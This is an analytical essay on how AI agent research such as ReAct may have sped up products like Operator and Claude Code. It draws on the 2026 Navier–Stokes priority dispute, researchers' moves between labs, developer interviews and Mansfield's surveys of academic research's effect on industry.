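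Long gaps are also hard to interpret. In Edwin Mansfield's survey of industrial companies, the average lag between academic research and the products that depended on it was about seven years, so a gap of two or three years between AutoGen and a product would be little evidence that the developers didn't use the paper. They may have read it at once and waited for a model good enough to make the method work. They may also have forgotten it, or never read it and found the method when they needed it. The gap would be the same in all these cases if the product had to wait for a better base model.

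### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026, two groups announced closely related mathematical results in fluid mechanics about 12 hours apart. During the argument that followed, dates came out that outsiders normally never get. As with papers and products, the question was whether one group took an idea from the other or reached it independently.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. Of the four versions in the official statement, A and B say that blowup can't happen, while C and D say that it can and allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. The Euler equations are a simpler set for fluids without viscosity.

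Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, worked on such equations for about a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They used several AI models, including OpenAI's coding agent Codex. According to Buckmaster, as reported in Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, they obtained blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force on 15 August. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that by 22 August they had a version checked in Lean, a language for computer-verifiable proofs. They planned a better write-up, but published just before midnight on 7 September after OpenAI heard of their progress.

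The next day OpenAI published a proof of version C, which also settles D. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the effort to 1 September, when OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August and set it to work on all the open Millennium problems. The agents had a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first one started.

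The two groups made their announcements at nearly the same time, but their Euler results were further apart. OpenAI's agents took about 50 hours to produce theirs, which has no outside force, so they can't have finished before 3 September, about 19 days after Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair had the forced version first.

#### What each side says

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's account of asking OpenAI staff on 6 September when they had sent the first prompt. He says they eventually agreed that it was after information about his work had reached the company. He was alarmed to hear that OpenAI's proof used a force, because almost nobody else he knew of was taking that route. He had also put drafts into Codex throughout the project, and says he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained on them. But he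 wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and was not accusing anyone.

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. It says it gave all four versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, which would explain why some of them worked on versions with a force. After the Euler solution, it moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to build on. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematics research, said his team did not use the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models.

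The two sides also disagree about their talks before publication. Buckmaster says Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author because he works for a competitor, and Bubeck has called the allegations false and inflammatory. That part of the dispute concerns credit and conduct, and provides little evidence of where the method came from.

They do agree that the rumour prompted OpenAI's effort. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was curious whether its own could (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). So even by OpenAI's account, unpublished work brought its result forward, much as GPT-3 gave DeepMind an organizational push. The mathematician Terence Tao worried that people would stop sharing promising directions if a rumour could set off so much computing. A researcher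 who withholds a paper may still prompt such an effort if news of the result gets out.

#### A shared published source

The methods could also be similar because both groups started from the same public work. Quanta Magazine reports that both relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The strategy is roughly to build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, and combine them into a new solution that blows up, but the combined force may no longer be smooth. By 2023 the two had proved blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a force that was not smooth, so anyone who read their papers could see that the next step was to make the force smooth.

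The European Mathematical Society (2026) describes OpenAI's strategy as closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose work OpenAI's paper cites. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, so a shared source is plausible. The two groups would then have taken the same step within weeks of each other, three years after it became visible, because AI models had only just become good enough to take it. In that case, "independent invention" would mean that OpenAI worked independently of Buckmaster and Alpöge but relied on the same earlier publications.

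Sources disagree about how similar the proofs are. OpenAI says they differ significantly. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports Bubeck as saying that the Euler proofs used totally different means, but describes the Navier–Stokes proof as following a method similar to the pair's. Both descriptions could be accurate if the groups followed the same general strategy but carried it out differently. In a post collected in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), Alpöge wrote that his first impression was that OpenAI's proof looked more like another Euler proof he and Buckmaster had than the one they published.

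If OpenAI did assign versions C and D to separate groups, the presence of a force alone is weak evidence of a leak, because some agents would have tried that route anyway. Similar details could be much stronger evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a particular construction had an 80% chance of appearing in OpenAI's proof if the method had leaked and a 40% chance if the agents had only the published papers. Finding it would favor a leak by a likelihood ratio of 2. If the construction was an arbitrary choice that the agents had only a 4% chance of making by themselves, the ratio would be 20. Much of the disagreement is about how probable the similarities were without a leak, which mathematicians who know the earlier papers well are best placed to judge.

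#### Records that would bear on the dispute

OpenAI's internal messages from around 1 September would be the most useful records for the claim about the method, because they would contain whatever rumour the team had heard. A rumour that somebody had solved a problem reveals much less than a rumour that somebody had solved it with a smooth force. According to posts in eChai Ventures' collection, Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research organization Epoch AI, tried to trace the rumour and was told that the original version was that Claude had proved Navier–Stokes "true". If OpenAI's team heard only that, the rumour pointed towards versions A and B and away from the method that worked. But in the same collection, the economist Kevin Bryan says that OpenAI chose its approach partly because of rumours about a strategy that might work.

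The prompts matter too, especially the later ones. OpenAI says that during the run it used Codex to gather the best insights from each group of agents and pass them to other groups, and that these prompts drew on the agents' intermediate results. It says it offered the pair access to all its prompts. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes. If timestamped, these messages should show when the key construction first appeared and what the agents had read just before. The published paper is less helpful because it lists only OpenAI as its author. An anonymous essay, the Belgian Mathematical Society's *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), objects that readers therefore can't separate the origin of the strategy from the contributions of the staff and the agents.

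The order of events leaves open whether the drafts entered the training data, whereas it ruled this out for ReAct and GPT-4. The pair had their Euler result almost two weeks before training began on 28 August. Buckmaster took that date as an admission that OpenAI had trained on data from after their discovery, but the start date of a training run doesn't show when the company collected the data.

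OpenAI first said it was unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. A day later, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, the company told the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training. That period includes the August breakthrough but not drafts from earlier in the year, and the statement covers only Buckmaster's prompts.

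Buckmaster has called for an independent investigator, who could check both statements against a dated inventory of the training data. Buckmaster's account settings would also help. Mills reports that OpenAI doesn't train on what enterprise customers enter by default, and that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. Live Science found it unclear which kind of account Buckmaster had. OpenAI has searched training data for specific text before, and its checks on GPT-4 found that parts of BIG-bench, a public test set, had been included by accident. A similar search could look for the drafts, though it could miss reworded ideas.

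OpenAI could also rerun the experiment, which is impossible with human inventors. It could give versions C and D to a copy of the model that had never been trained on the pair's sessions, and count how often the agents found a similar proof. The copy would have to have been saved before the proofs became public, because later models may have learned the method from them. Company representatives said an effort like the original would cost a customer $15 million, so many full repetitions are unlikely, but the Euler problem needed only about 100 agents.

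## Researchers who move between universities and AI companies

The same name sometimes appears on a paper and, a few years later, on a product's contributor list. Shunyu Yao, for example, was first author of ReAct and then worked on two of OpenAI's first agent products. His move alone does not show that he took ReAct to OpenAI, because the company could have learned about it from the paper without hiring him. Even if he did bring the idea, its publication may not have mattered, since he could have brought it without publishing it.

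### Shunyu Yao's career

Yao began a PhD at Princeton in 2019 and worked on ReAct as an intern at Google. A digest attached to Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026) also lists research at Microsoft, IBM and Sierra, a start-up that makes customer-service agents. Yao calls himself a researcher at OpenAI on his web page, last updated in August 2024, but gives no start date.

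OpenAI's launch announcements are the best evidence of what he worked on there. *Introducing Operator* (2025) lists him as one of 18 core contributors to Operator, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, and *Introducing deep research* (2025) lists him as one of 13 core research contributors to deep research. He left in September 2025, according to The Standard's *Former OpenAI technical researcher Tian Yonglong joins Tencent's LLM team*, and in December the Chinese internet company Tencent announced him as its chief AI scientist. He still had the job in November 2026, when Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models Without Chasing Benchmarks* reported on a public question session about the company's new Hy4 model.

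| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Starts PhD at Princeton |
| October 2022 | Posts ReAct, after an internship at Google |
| Before mid-2024 | Works at Sierra |
| June or August 2024 | Joins OpenAI |
| 23 January 2025 | OpenAI launches Operator |
| 2 February 2025 | OpenAI launches deep research |
| September 2025 | Leaves OpenAI |
| 17 December 2025 | Tencent announces his appointment |

Sources disagree about when Yao Shunyu joined OpenAI. The Caixin digest gives June 2024, but it is AI-written and puts the Tencent appointment in the wrong year. Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (姚顺雨)* (2026) gives June in its career summary and August in the profile below it. Depending on the day, a June start would have been 207 to 236 days before Operator's launch, and an August start 145 to 175 days.

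Whether a researcher joined OpenAI in early June or in August could affect what they contributed to Operator. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that building a new idea into Operator took six months and that OpenAI stopped changing the product a month before launch. Someone who arrived in early June would have had just enough time to get their own idea into the launch version, but someone who arrived in August would not. Either could have improved work already under way.

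Both dates are probably too late for Yao to have started the project. On 7 February 2024, Palazzolo and Efrati's *OpenAI Shifts AI Battleground to Software That Operates Devices, Automates Tasks* reported that OpenAI was developing an agent that would take over a customer's device, for example to move data from a document into a spreadsheet. Reuters' *OpenAI developing software that operates devices, automates tasks* (2024) adds that the software would handle web tasks such as booking flights, and that the report relied on one person with knowledge of the matter. OpenAI had evidently decided to build this kind of agent almost four months before the earlier date, though it might have abandoned that version and started again.

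### What OpenAI had without him

Yao's *Research Statement*, written during his PhD, proposed a general-purpose agent that would read the pixels on a screen and use a mouse and keyboard. Operator's model works this way, according to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025). The idea was older than Yao's PhD. In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a software platform on which an AI controlled a computer by looking at pixels and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse, but the company did not yet have a model good enough to make this useful. The two documents therefore do not by themselves show that OpenAI hired Yao and then built his plan.

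Operator's loop resembles ReAct. The model receives a screenshot, reasons in words about what to do next, then clicks, scrolls or types, and repeats this until it finishes or needs the user. OpenAI calls the reasoning an "inner monologue" and names no outside source for the method. Yao may well have discussed ReAct with his colleagues, but the paper had been public for 27 months when Operator launched, so they could have copied its loop without him.

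OpenAI also had people with long experience of web agents. Yao is not among the six "foundational research contributors" to Operator. One of the six, Reiichiro Nakano, co-led the research and had been first author of WebGPT, OpenAI's browsing model from 2021. Three more WebGPT authors, Christina Kim, Long Ouyang and Kevin Button, appear further down the list. Kim's biography in OpenAI's *Alternative Paths to Becoming a Research Scientist* (2024) also credits her with work on ChatGPT's browsing feature. If the presence of one ReAct author on the list is evidence of ReAct's influence on Operator, the same reasoning applies to WebGPT, which has four.

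Contributor lists can't show which contributions mattered more. OpenAI doesn't define "foundational" or "core", and the core group seems to include both researchers and engineers who built the product. Someone in the third tier might have supplied the idea that made the training work.

Anthropic's experience shows that a frontier developer could build a product like Operator without employing Yao, the ReAct author, though not necessarily one as good. Yao never worked at Anthropic, which launched its own computer-use feature in October 2024, three months before Operator. Willison, in *Introducing Operator*, thought the two interfaces looked very similar. On OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks, Operator's model succeeded 38.1% of the time, against 22.0% for the previous best. Yao may have contributed to that improvement, but OpenAI has not said what produced it.

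In a September 2024 interview quoted by Tech Buzz China, Yao listed OpenAI's models, infrastructure and "some established directions" among its advantages. This suggests that the hire resulted partly from OpenAI's interest in agents. If so, the company's later agent products would be associated with his arrival even if he had contributed nothing to them.

### What a person can bring

Much of what a researcher knows never gets into a paper. Some of it is tacit knowledge, know-how that people carry with them but find hard to write down. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None of the scientists he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

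ReAct is easier to copy than most software, and software is easier to copy than a laser. Yao and colleagues published their prompts, and they describe writing them as simply typing thoughts above actions, with no special choice of format or examples. A competent programmer could reproduce the method without meeting them.

How to make an agent work reliably is harder to learn from the ReAct paper. To see why ReAct failed, Yao and colleagues sampled wrong answers on HotpotQA and labelled them by hand. Bad reasoning accounted for 47% of the failures, often with the model repeating the same thoughts and actions, and searches that returned nothing useful accounted for 23%. The paper reports these percentages in a short table, but someone who has read the transcripts will also have a sense of what a run looks like just before it goes wrong, which is useful when designing training tasks. They may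 also remember remedies that were tried and left out of the paper.

A new employee can also bring unpublished results, including failures. Knowing that an approach doesn't work could save a team several months, but outsiders would see no trace of that knowledge, because the product would lack the failed feature.

Judgement about what to work on may matter most when the employee is senior enough to act on it. According to 郑 (2026), in *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯*, Yao had Tencent's language model and its consumer app Yuanbao designed together, cut a large amount of unhelpful training data, and turned the team's attention from public leaderboards to users' experience. None of this is in the ReAct paper, which made him famous. These are the company's own accounts of a prominent hire, and a new head of department tends to get credit for work that was already under way. Still, if even half of it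 is accurate, his main effect on Tencent's models had little to do with that paper.

Biographies tend to blur the difference between a researcher's career and a paper's influence on a product. Innovators Under 35's prize profile, *Shunyu Yao*, describes ReAct and Yao's test environments, then introduces Operator and deep research with the words "Building on this foundation". That wording fairly describes his career, but it isn't evidence that either product depended on the ReAct paper.

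### Separating the person from the paper

The paper may or may not appear, and its author may or may not join the company, so there are four cases to compare. This example uses invented numbers and supposes that the product would come out in the following months.

| | Author joins the company | Author goes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Paper published | Month 10 | Month 12 |
| Paper not published | Month 11 | Month 15 |

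Publication brings the product forward by three months if the author goes elsewhere, but by only one month if she joins the company, because it would have learned the method from her anyway. Hiring her brings the product forward by four months without the paper and two months with it. Together, the paper and the hire bring it forward by five months. There is no single correct way to divide those five months between them, because each partly replaces the other.

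Publication and hiring may also depend on each other, because a company is more likely to hire someone whose work it has read. Tencent's recruiters noticed Yao at a conference in 2024 and stayed in touch for more than a year, according to *执掌腾讯AI的姚顺雨，坐到了马化腾旁边* (零态LT, 2026). If the author in the table would not have got the job without the paper, withholding it would delay the company from month 10 to month 15. The effect of publication is then the full five months, even if nobody at the company ever uses the method as written.

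The researcher from the first section can consider her own career plans, which outsiders can't know, when deciding whether to publish. If she has already accepted a job at a frontier developer, her paper will probably do little to speed up that company and more to help its competitors. If she plans to stay at her university, the paper is the main way any frontier developer will learn the method.

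### Studies of learning by hiring

Economists and management researchers call this channel learning by hiring, and have mostly studied it with patents. In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999), Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut tested whether patents citing important semiconductor patents came from the same region as the patents they cited more often than non-citing patents of similar technology and date did. They found this pattern in only some regions, most clearly Silicon Valley. They then followed the patent holders' careers and found that knowledge stayed local where engineers moved between local companies. In those regions, at least some of the apparent spread of ideas between companies came from people changing jobs.

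*Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), by Jaeyong Song, Almeida and Geraldine Wu, examined the patents of engineers who had moved from American companies to foreign ones. The new employer was more likely to draw on the old employer's knowledge when it was less committed to its existing line of research, when the engineer's expertise was far from its own, and when the engineer worked outside its core technology. OpenAI in 2024 fits none of these conditions well, because it had worked on web agents for three years and was hiring Yao, an agent researcher, to work on agents. By this pattern, Yao should have made less difference there than he would have at a company new to agents.

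Both studies face the problem that companies hire from fields they are already entering. Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal dealt with this more directly in *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011). They measured how much more often a company cited a recruit's earlier patents after hiring her, and compared that with the change for similar patents by people it hadn't hired. On average, citations were about 219% higher than they would have been without the hire. Almost half of the increase came from recruits citing their own earlier work, so the total overstates how much their colleagues learned.

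The company could have read the inventor's earlier patents at any time, but its citations to them tripled only after she arrived. This suggests that companies leave many public ideas unused until somebody who understands them joins. However, some of the added citations may not reflect use, because American patent applicants have to disclose relevant earlier inventions that they know of, and an inventor knows her own. No such duty applies to AI papers and system cards, so a similar study of AI companies would need another measure of use.

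### Other careers

Jason Wei's career fits the idea of a method moving with its author better than Yao's does. He was first author of Google's 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, then moved to OpenAI in 2023. On his own page, Wei describes his work on o1, which OpenAI trained to do chain-of-thought reasoning through reinforcement learning. OpenAI names him among o1's 21 foundational contributors. He is also a foundational contributor to deep research, which OpenAI trained with o1's reinforcement learning methods.

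But OpenAI had done its own research on this too. Karl Cobbe, another of the 21, led a 2021 OpenAI paper, published a few months before Wei's, in which GPT-3 learned to write out its solutions to school mathematics problems and a second model picked the best one. Wei's move is good evidence that he worked on the product and that OpenAI valued his expertise, but it can't show that OpenAI would have taken longer to train a reasoning model without him.

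Jacob Hilton, the second author of WebGPT, later left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center, where he has worked on mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. That research has no obvious connection to web browsing. If he had instead joined a company that later launched a browsing agent, someone would probably have cited his move as evidence that WebGPT influenced the product, whatever he worked on there.

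A search that works backwards from a successful product can easily miss researchers who did not join AI companies. Princeton University's *Current Members*, a page kept by a language research group, lists former members who went on to further study, a non-profit institute and the trading firm Jane Street. A fair test would start with everyone who published an agent paper in a given year and record where each person went and what they worked on.

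Moves to industry are also common enough that a single move is weak evidence that a company used a researcher's published work. According to Stanford University's AI Index report for 2024, 40.9% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2011, about the same share as went into academia. By 2022, 70.7% went into industry and 20.0% into academia. At the 2022 rate, if one in ten of those who go into industry joined a particular frontier developer (an invented figure), there would be about a 95% chance that it employed at least one of 40 students who had written agent papers, even if it hired without regard to what they wrote.

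Matching researchers by name can also produce false links. A different Shunyu Yao was a theoretical physicist before he joined Anthropic, where he worked on reinforcement learning for coding and tool use that went into Claude 3.7. He is now at Google DeepMind. The Princeton Shunyu Yao is an author of SWE-agent, the 2024 paper on coding agents, and Anthropic launched Claude Code together with Claude 3.7 in February 2025. A program that matched authors to employees by name would therefore produce convincing but false evidence that a SWE-agent author worked at Anthropic while the company was building a coding agent.

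### Internships and joint affiliations

Most of ReAct's authors worked at Google, so it is misleading to describe it as university research that companies later picked up. Four of those Google researchers also co-wrote Tree of Thoughts, the 2023 paper in which Yao had a model explore several lines of reasoning and choose between them. Coakley and colleagues count a paper as industry research if at least one author works in industry, and by that rule both papers qualify. Counting by the first author's university would assign both to Princeton.

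Yao's supervisor, Karthik Narasimhan, co-wrote OpenAI's 2018 paper on the first GPT model with three others, then became a professor at Princeton and later also head of research at Sierra. He and Yao helped write τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that Sierra published in 2024. Sierra's co-founder Bret Taylor chairs OpenAI's board, as Caixin Global notes. People around the Princeton group therefore had ways of talking to OpenAI long before Yao took a job there, and OpenAI could have learned from him before his start date, though these links are not evidence that anyone passed on a particular idea.

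University researchers also hear from companies that use their work. In his research statement, Yao writes that OpenAI and Google had widely used WebShop, his simulated shopping site for testing web agents, "for agent evaluation and development". If that is right, a published test affected work inside both companies before he joined either as an employee. But researchers write such statements to get jobs, and he gives no details of how the companies used WebShop.

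A company that hosts a research intern knows about the intern's work before it is published. Google's staff, for example, knew about ReAct while they were working on it. To establish when the company learned of the work, an investigator would need the dates of the internship and of any internal talks, which companies rarely publish.

The host company can also make the research possible. The main ReAct experiments used PaLM, which people outside Google could not use at the time, so the paper in that form depended on the internship. But a student with no connection to Google could have tested the same idea on GPT-3, which OpenAI was already selling access to, and published the results. In an appendix, Yao and colleagues report that ReAct did better with GPT-3 than with PaLM.

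## Interviews, memoirs and surveys of developers

The people who built a product are best placed to say where its design came from, and some have talked about it publicly. They mention things that don't appear in a system card or a contributor list, especially ideas they tried and abandoned. But interviewers rarely ask how long the work would have taken without a particular paper. Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, asked 76 companies a similar question, but about academic research as a whole.

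### OpenAI's agent team

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator and deep research. Three of its developers, Isa Fulford, Casey Chu and Edward Sun, explain how they made it in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*.

The developers name only sources inside OpenAI. The idea of merging Operator and deep research came from comparing their weaknesses. Operator could click buttons and fill in forms but was poor at reading long articles, and deep research was the reverse. A colleague who analysed what people typed into Operator also found that many wanted it to do research before acting, such as researching a trip before booking it. The training technique for the combined agent came from OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The team gave the agent a text browser, a visual browser and a command line on one virtual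 machine. They set it hard tasks without telling it which tool to use when, and rewarded it for finishing them correctly and efficiently.

The oldest source they mention is World of Bits, a 2017 platform on which OpenAI tried to train agents to use websites with a keyboard and mouse. Chu says the computer-use part of the new project was code-named "World of Bits 2". A code name is probably better evidence than a recollection, because a team usually chooses one during the work. But the name could be an affectionate joke, and it doesn't show that the team reused anything from 2017.

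None of the three describes a design that the team tried and rejected, although training runs sometimes failed, partly because the team was running hundreds of thousands of virtual machines that all visited the internet at once. None of them says what would have happened without a particular paper, and the hosts don't ask. One host invites them to explain how the system works "to the extent that you can share".

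Chu gives some evidence about *M*, the date when everything except the method was ready. Asked why computer use works now when World of Bits did not, Chu credits the scale of training, which he guesses has grown about 100,000-fold. The team spent two or three years getting the model to complete basic tasks, which it had to do before reinforcement learning could help. If the model was the bottleneck for that long, a published method for running the agent's loop probably did little to speed up the launch.

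Yao, who worked on both of the earlier products, gives a different explanation in his April 2025 essay *The Second Half*. He writes that OpenAI first planned to turn computers and the web into game-like environments and solve them with clever learning algorithms. The resulting agents could learn one game but could not play others well, because they lacked general knowledge. Models later got that knowledge from training on huge amounts of text, but it was still not enough for operating computers, which is less like ordinary text than chatting is. Yao had run into this problem in 2019, when he built an agent on GPT-2 to play text adventure games. The agent needed millions of training steps to improve at a single game and could not transfer what it learned to another.

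He says the solution was to let the agent reason in words before acting, and he refers readers to ReAct for the original story. His "recipe" for agents consists of training on text, scale, and reasoning combined with acting. He credits the recipe with OpenAI's reasoning models, the Chinese model R1, deep research and the model behind Operator.

Chu and Yao both worked on OpenAI's agents, but they explain the same change differently. Chu thinks it was essentially scale, while Yao adds reasoning. Sun's remark that the team used o1's technique supports Yao, since o1 learned through that technique to reason before answering. But it doesn't show that OpenAI got the idea of adding reasoning from the ReAct paper. Yao doesn't claim that it did, or that OpenAI would have been slower if he hadn't published. He ends the passage with Steve Jobs's remark that you can only connect the dots looking backward.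 This is a limitation of memoirs too, because an author looking back from a successful product will see the path that led to it more easily than other paths that might have led there.

### Where ReAct came from

Latent Space's *Language Agents*, a 2024 podcast with Yao and Harrison Chase, who created the agent-building library LangChain, has better evidence about independent invention.

Yao dates the prototype of ReAct to about November 2021, eleven months before the paper. He was still working on text adventure games, and noticed that a person who sees a monster will think about finding a sword first. He let his agents think in the same way, but the games were too hard and it didn't work well. Then he went to Google, where people cared less about text games and more about practical tasks, and the same idea worked on Wikipedia questions and a simpler game. After having the idea, he needed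 several more months to find tasks on which it helped. A company that thought of it independently might have needed them too, unless it began with practical tasks.

Chase remembers that he and others were already trying to get language models to call outside software but had difficulty making them do it reliably. He saw ReAct as a step in that direction and liked it for being simple and general. His account suggests that *I*, the date of independent invention, was not far off, because several people were experimenting with the same goal. But Chase does not say that any of them were about to add written reasoning between the calls, and neither he nor Yao estimates how long that would have taken.

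Yao says the ReAct paper made two contributions. The first was a single general way for a model to deal with any environment, which he says was not obvious at the time but soon became trivial. The second was pairing tool use with an inner monologue, which he thought was still not trivial in 2024 because the standard way of calling tools left it out. Chase says developers probably no longer use the original prompt much, and he doesn't know whether to call a modern tool-calling loop ReAct. Since even he is unsure, developers asked whether they used ReAct will probably mean different things by it.

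### The Claude Code team

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, and Cat Wu, its product manager, discuss its origins in Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a May 2025 podcast. Cherny says there was "no master plan". After joining Anthropic, he tried different uses of the company's public API, and one early experiment identified the music he was playing. Once he let the tool run commands and write code, he began using it every day, and the other engineers and researchers at Anthropic soon did the same.

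He doesn't mention any research paper in this account of how the product began. He credits a company principle, "do the simple thing first", and says that his colleagues also use rival coding tools. He does refer to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, which argues that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the problem. The essay doesn't contain a technique that anyone could find in the product's code, and it seems to have influenced mainly what the team left out.

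Cherny is unusually open about alternatives. These are the choices he described, as they stood in May 2025:

| Part of the product | Considered or tried | Shipped | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory between sessions | Elaborate memory designs, with ideas from research and outside products | A text file that the program loads automatically | It was the simplest thing that could work |
| Searching a codebase | An index built in advance, then several search tools | The model runs ordinary text searches, as many as it needs | It worked much better, and an index goes out of date and has to be stored securely |
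| Conversations that grow too long | Rewriting old tool calls, cutting old messages | Asking Claude to summarize the conversation | The model was good enough for the simple method |
| Planning | A separate planning mode, as in some rival tools | The user tells Claude to make a plan | The team preferred to keep the product free-form |

Claude Code's memory file is a clear case of developers knowing about research without using it. Cherny says there is "so much literature" on memory and that the team wanted to be inspired by it. If Anthropic had published a bibliography for Claude Code, it might well have included some of those papers.

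The search index is nearly the opposite case. It used retrieval-augmented generation, a method widely known from a 2020 paper, which fetches indexed passages that resemble the question and gives them to the model. Cherny says it worked pretty well in very early versions, so the published method may have helped the team build a usable prototype before disappearing from the product. Whether it saved any time depends on how well those versions would have worked with plain text search, which he doesn't say. He does say the team judged the final comparison mostly on "vibes", with some internal tests.

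The team has removed more since then. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, an interview by Willison (2026), Wu and her colleague Thariq Shihipar said that the standing instructions for the newest models had become 80% shorter. The newer models did better without the many examples that earlier ones had needed. The team also cut or softened rules such as "always verify", which were usually right but sometimes wrong. Older models still get the full instructions. Claude Code's use of prompting with examples, which ReAct also relied on, therefore depends on the year and the model.

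Interviews also can't reveal a source that the developer never knew about. Cherny estimated in 2025 that Claude Code had written 80 to 90% of its own code. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* (2026), he says the figure has been 100% for over six months. Claude may suggest a design it learned from a paper in its training data, and an engineer who accepts the suggestion could then sincerely say that no paper was involved.

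### Mansfield's counterfactual question

Unlike the podcast hosts, Mansfield asked companies how much their innovations depended on academic research. He drew a random sample of major American companies in seven manufacturing industries. The 76 companies made about a third of those industries' sales in 1985, and all of them supplied data, some after "considerable discussion and negotiation". He asked their top research executives what share of the new products and production processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985 could not have been developed without substantial delay if there had been no academic research in the 15 years before each was introduced. A substantial delay meant a year or more.

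He separately counted the innovations that a company could have developed without the research, but only with much more time and money. The table shows three of the seven industries and the average for all seven.

| Industry | Impossible without a year's delay or more: products / processes | Very substantial aid: products / processes | Average lag for the first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information processing | 11% / 11% | 17% / 16% | 7.0 years |
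| Drugs | 27% / 29% | 17% / 8% | 8.8 years |
| Oil | 1% / 1% | 1% / 1% | Not available |
| Average of all seven | 11% / 9% | 8% / 6% | 7.0 years |

Information processing was the largest group, with 25 companies. Its two categories add up to 28% of new products, so by the companies' own account, the other 72% didn't depend heavily on recent academic research.

The last column gives the time between the last academic finding that an innovation needed and the innovation's first sale. Mansfield excluded research more than 15 years old, which caps the lag at 15 years, so the true average is probably longer. The lag doesn't measure how much sooner the innovation arrived because of academic research, since a company could take seven years to use a finding that it would have made itself in the eighth.

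Mansfield separately reports that the companies thought the innovations that depended on academic research would have taken at least nine more years on average without it. If the other 89% of products would have arrived no later without that research, it brought the average new product forward by about one year.

Mansfield repeated the survey with 77 companies for innovations from 1986 to 1994. According to the summary in AcaWiki's *Academic research and industrial innovation*, the share of innovations that depended on recent academic research rose somewhat, staying above 10%, and the lag became significantly shorter. The similar results make chance error less likely, but both surveys could share the same bias.

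#### Applying the results to AI agents

The nine-year figure probably doesn't apply to AI agents. Mansfield attributes the long delay largely to incentives. Industrial researchers often had little reason to do the academics' work themselves, because it seemed to have no direct use or their companies couldn't have kept the benefits. Frontier developers have strong reasons to look for better ways to build agents, and OpenAI was training a browsing agent before ReAct existed. A comparable survey of agent developers would more likely find delays of months. Mansfield's one-year threshold would then exclude nearly all of them, since a paper that brought a product forward by nine months would count as having made no substantial difference.

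He also asked the companies to imagine a world without any recent academic research, which is closer to the field-wide policy that Shevlane and Dafoe have in mind than to one researcher's decision about one publication. Because the companies had to imagine that the research was never done, not just that it was never published, their answers can't isolate the effect of publication.

### How far to trust the answers

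The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed Mansfield's work at the request of a House committee, after the Bush administration had used it to argue for more spending on basic research. In *A Review of Edwin Mansfield's Estimate of the Rate of Return*, Webre (1993) thought the approach sensible and closer to how the economy works than earlier ones. But he called the judgement about delay "very subjective", because it is notoriously hard to predict how long research will take. He thought slightly different wording might have brought the results much closer to those of earlier surveys. One of these, from 1976, counted only innovations based on inventions conceived at universities, and its figure was about 7%.

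Webre also pointed out that Mansfield had estimated the return on academic research as a whole, which doesn't show the return on an extra dollar. For the same reason, it doesn't show the value of one more paper. The estimate also left out the value of the people universities train, which many analysts consider the most important benefit industry gets from universities.

Mansfield's main conclusion would hold despite a large error in the delay, but an estimate of acceleration would not. He calculated that society earned about 28% a year on its investment in academic research. To be cautious, he assumed a delay of eight years, and he noted that his findings would change relatively little if it were only three. Using three years in his equation lowers the return to about 20%, which is still high, because benefits far in the future count for little. The acceleration is the delay itself, so changing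 eight years to three cuts that estimate by more than half.

#### Hindsight

Cherny's two accounts show how a developer's explanation of a product can change within a year. In Latent Space's 2025 interview, he explains the bare terminal by saying that the team wanted a product that would become more useful as the models improved, so it didn't spend time on a polished interface. In 2026 he told Platformer that he used the terminal because it was the cheapest option, and that he built the first version in a couple of days. He also said that Anthropic already thought any product it built should involve coding, and that his team sensed a "product overhang", meaning that the model could do things that no existing product let it do.

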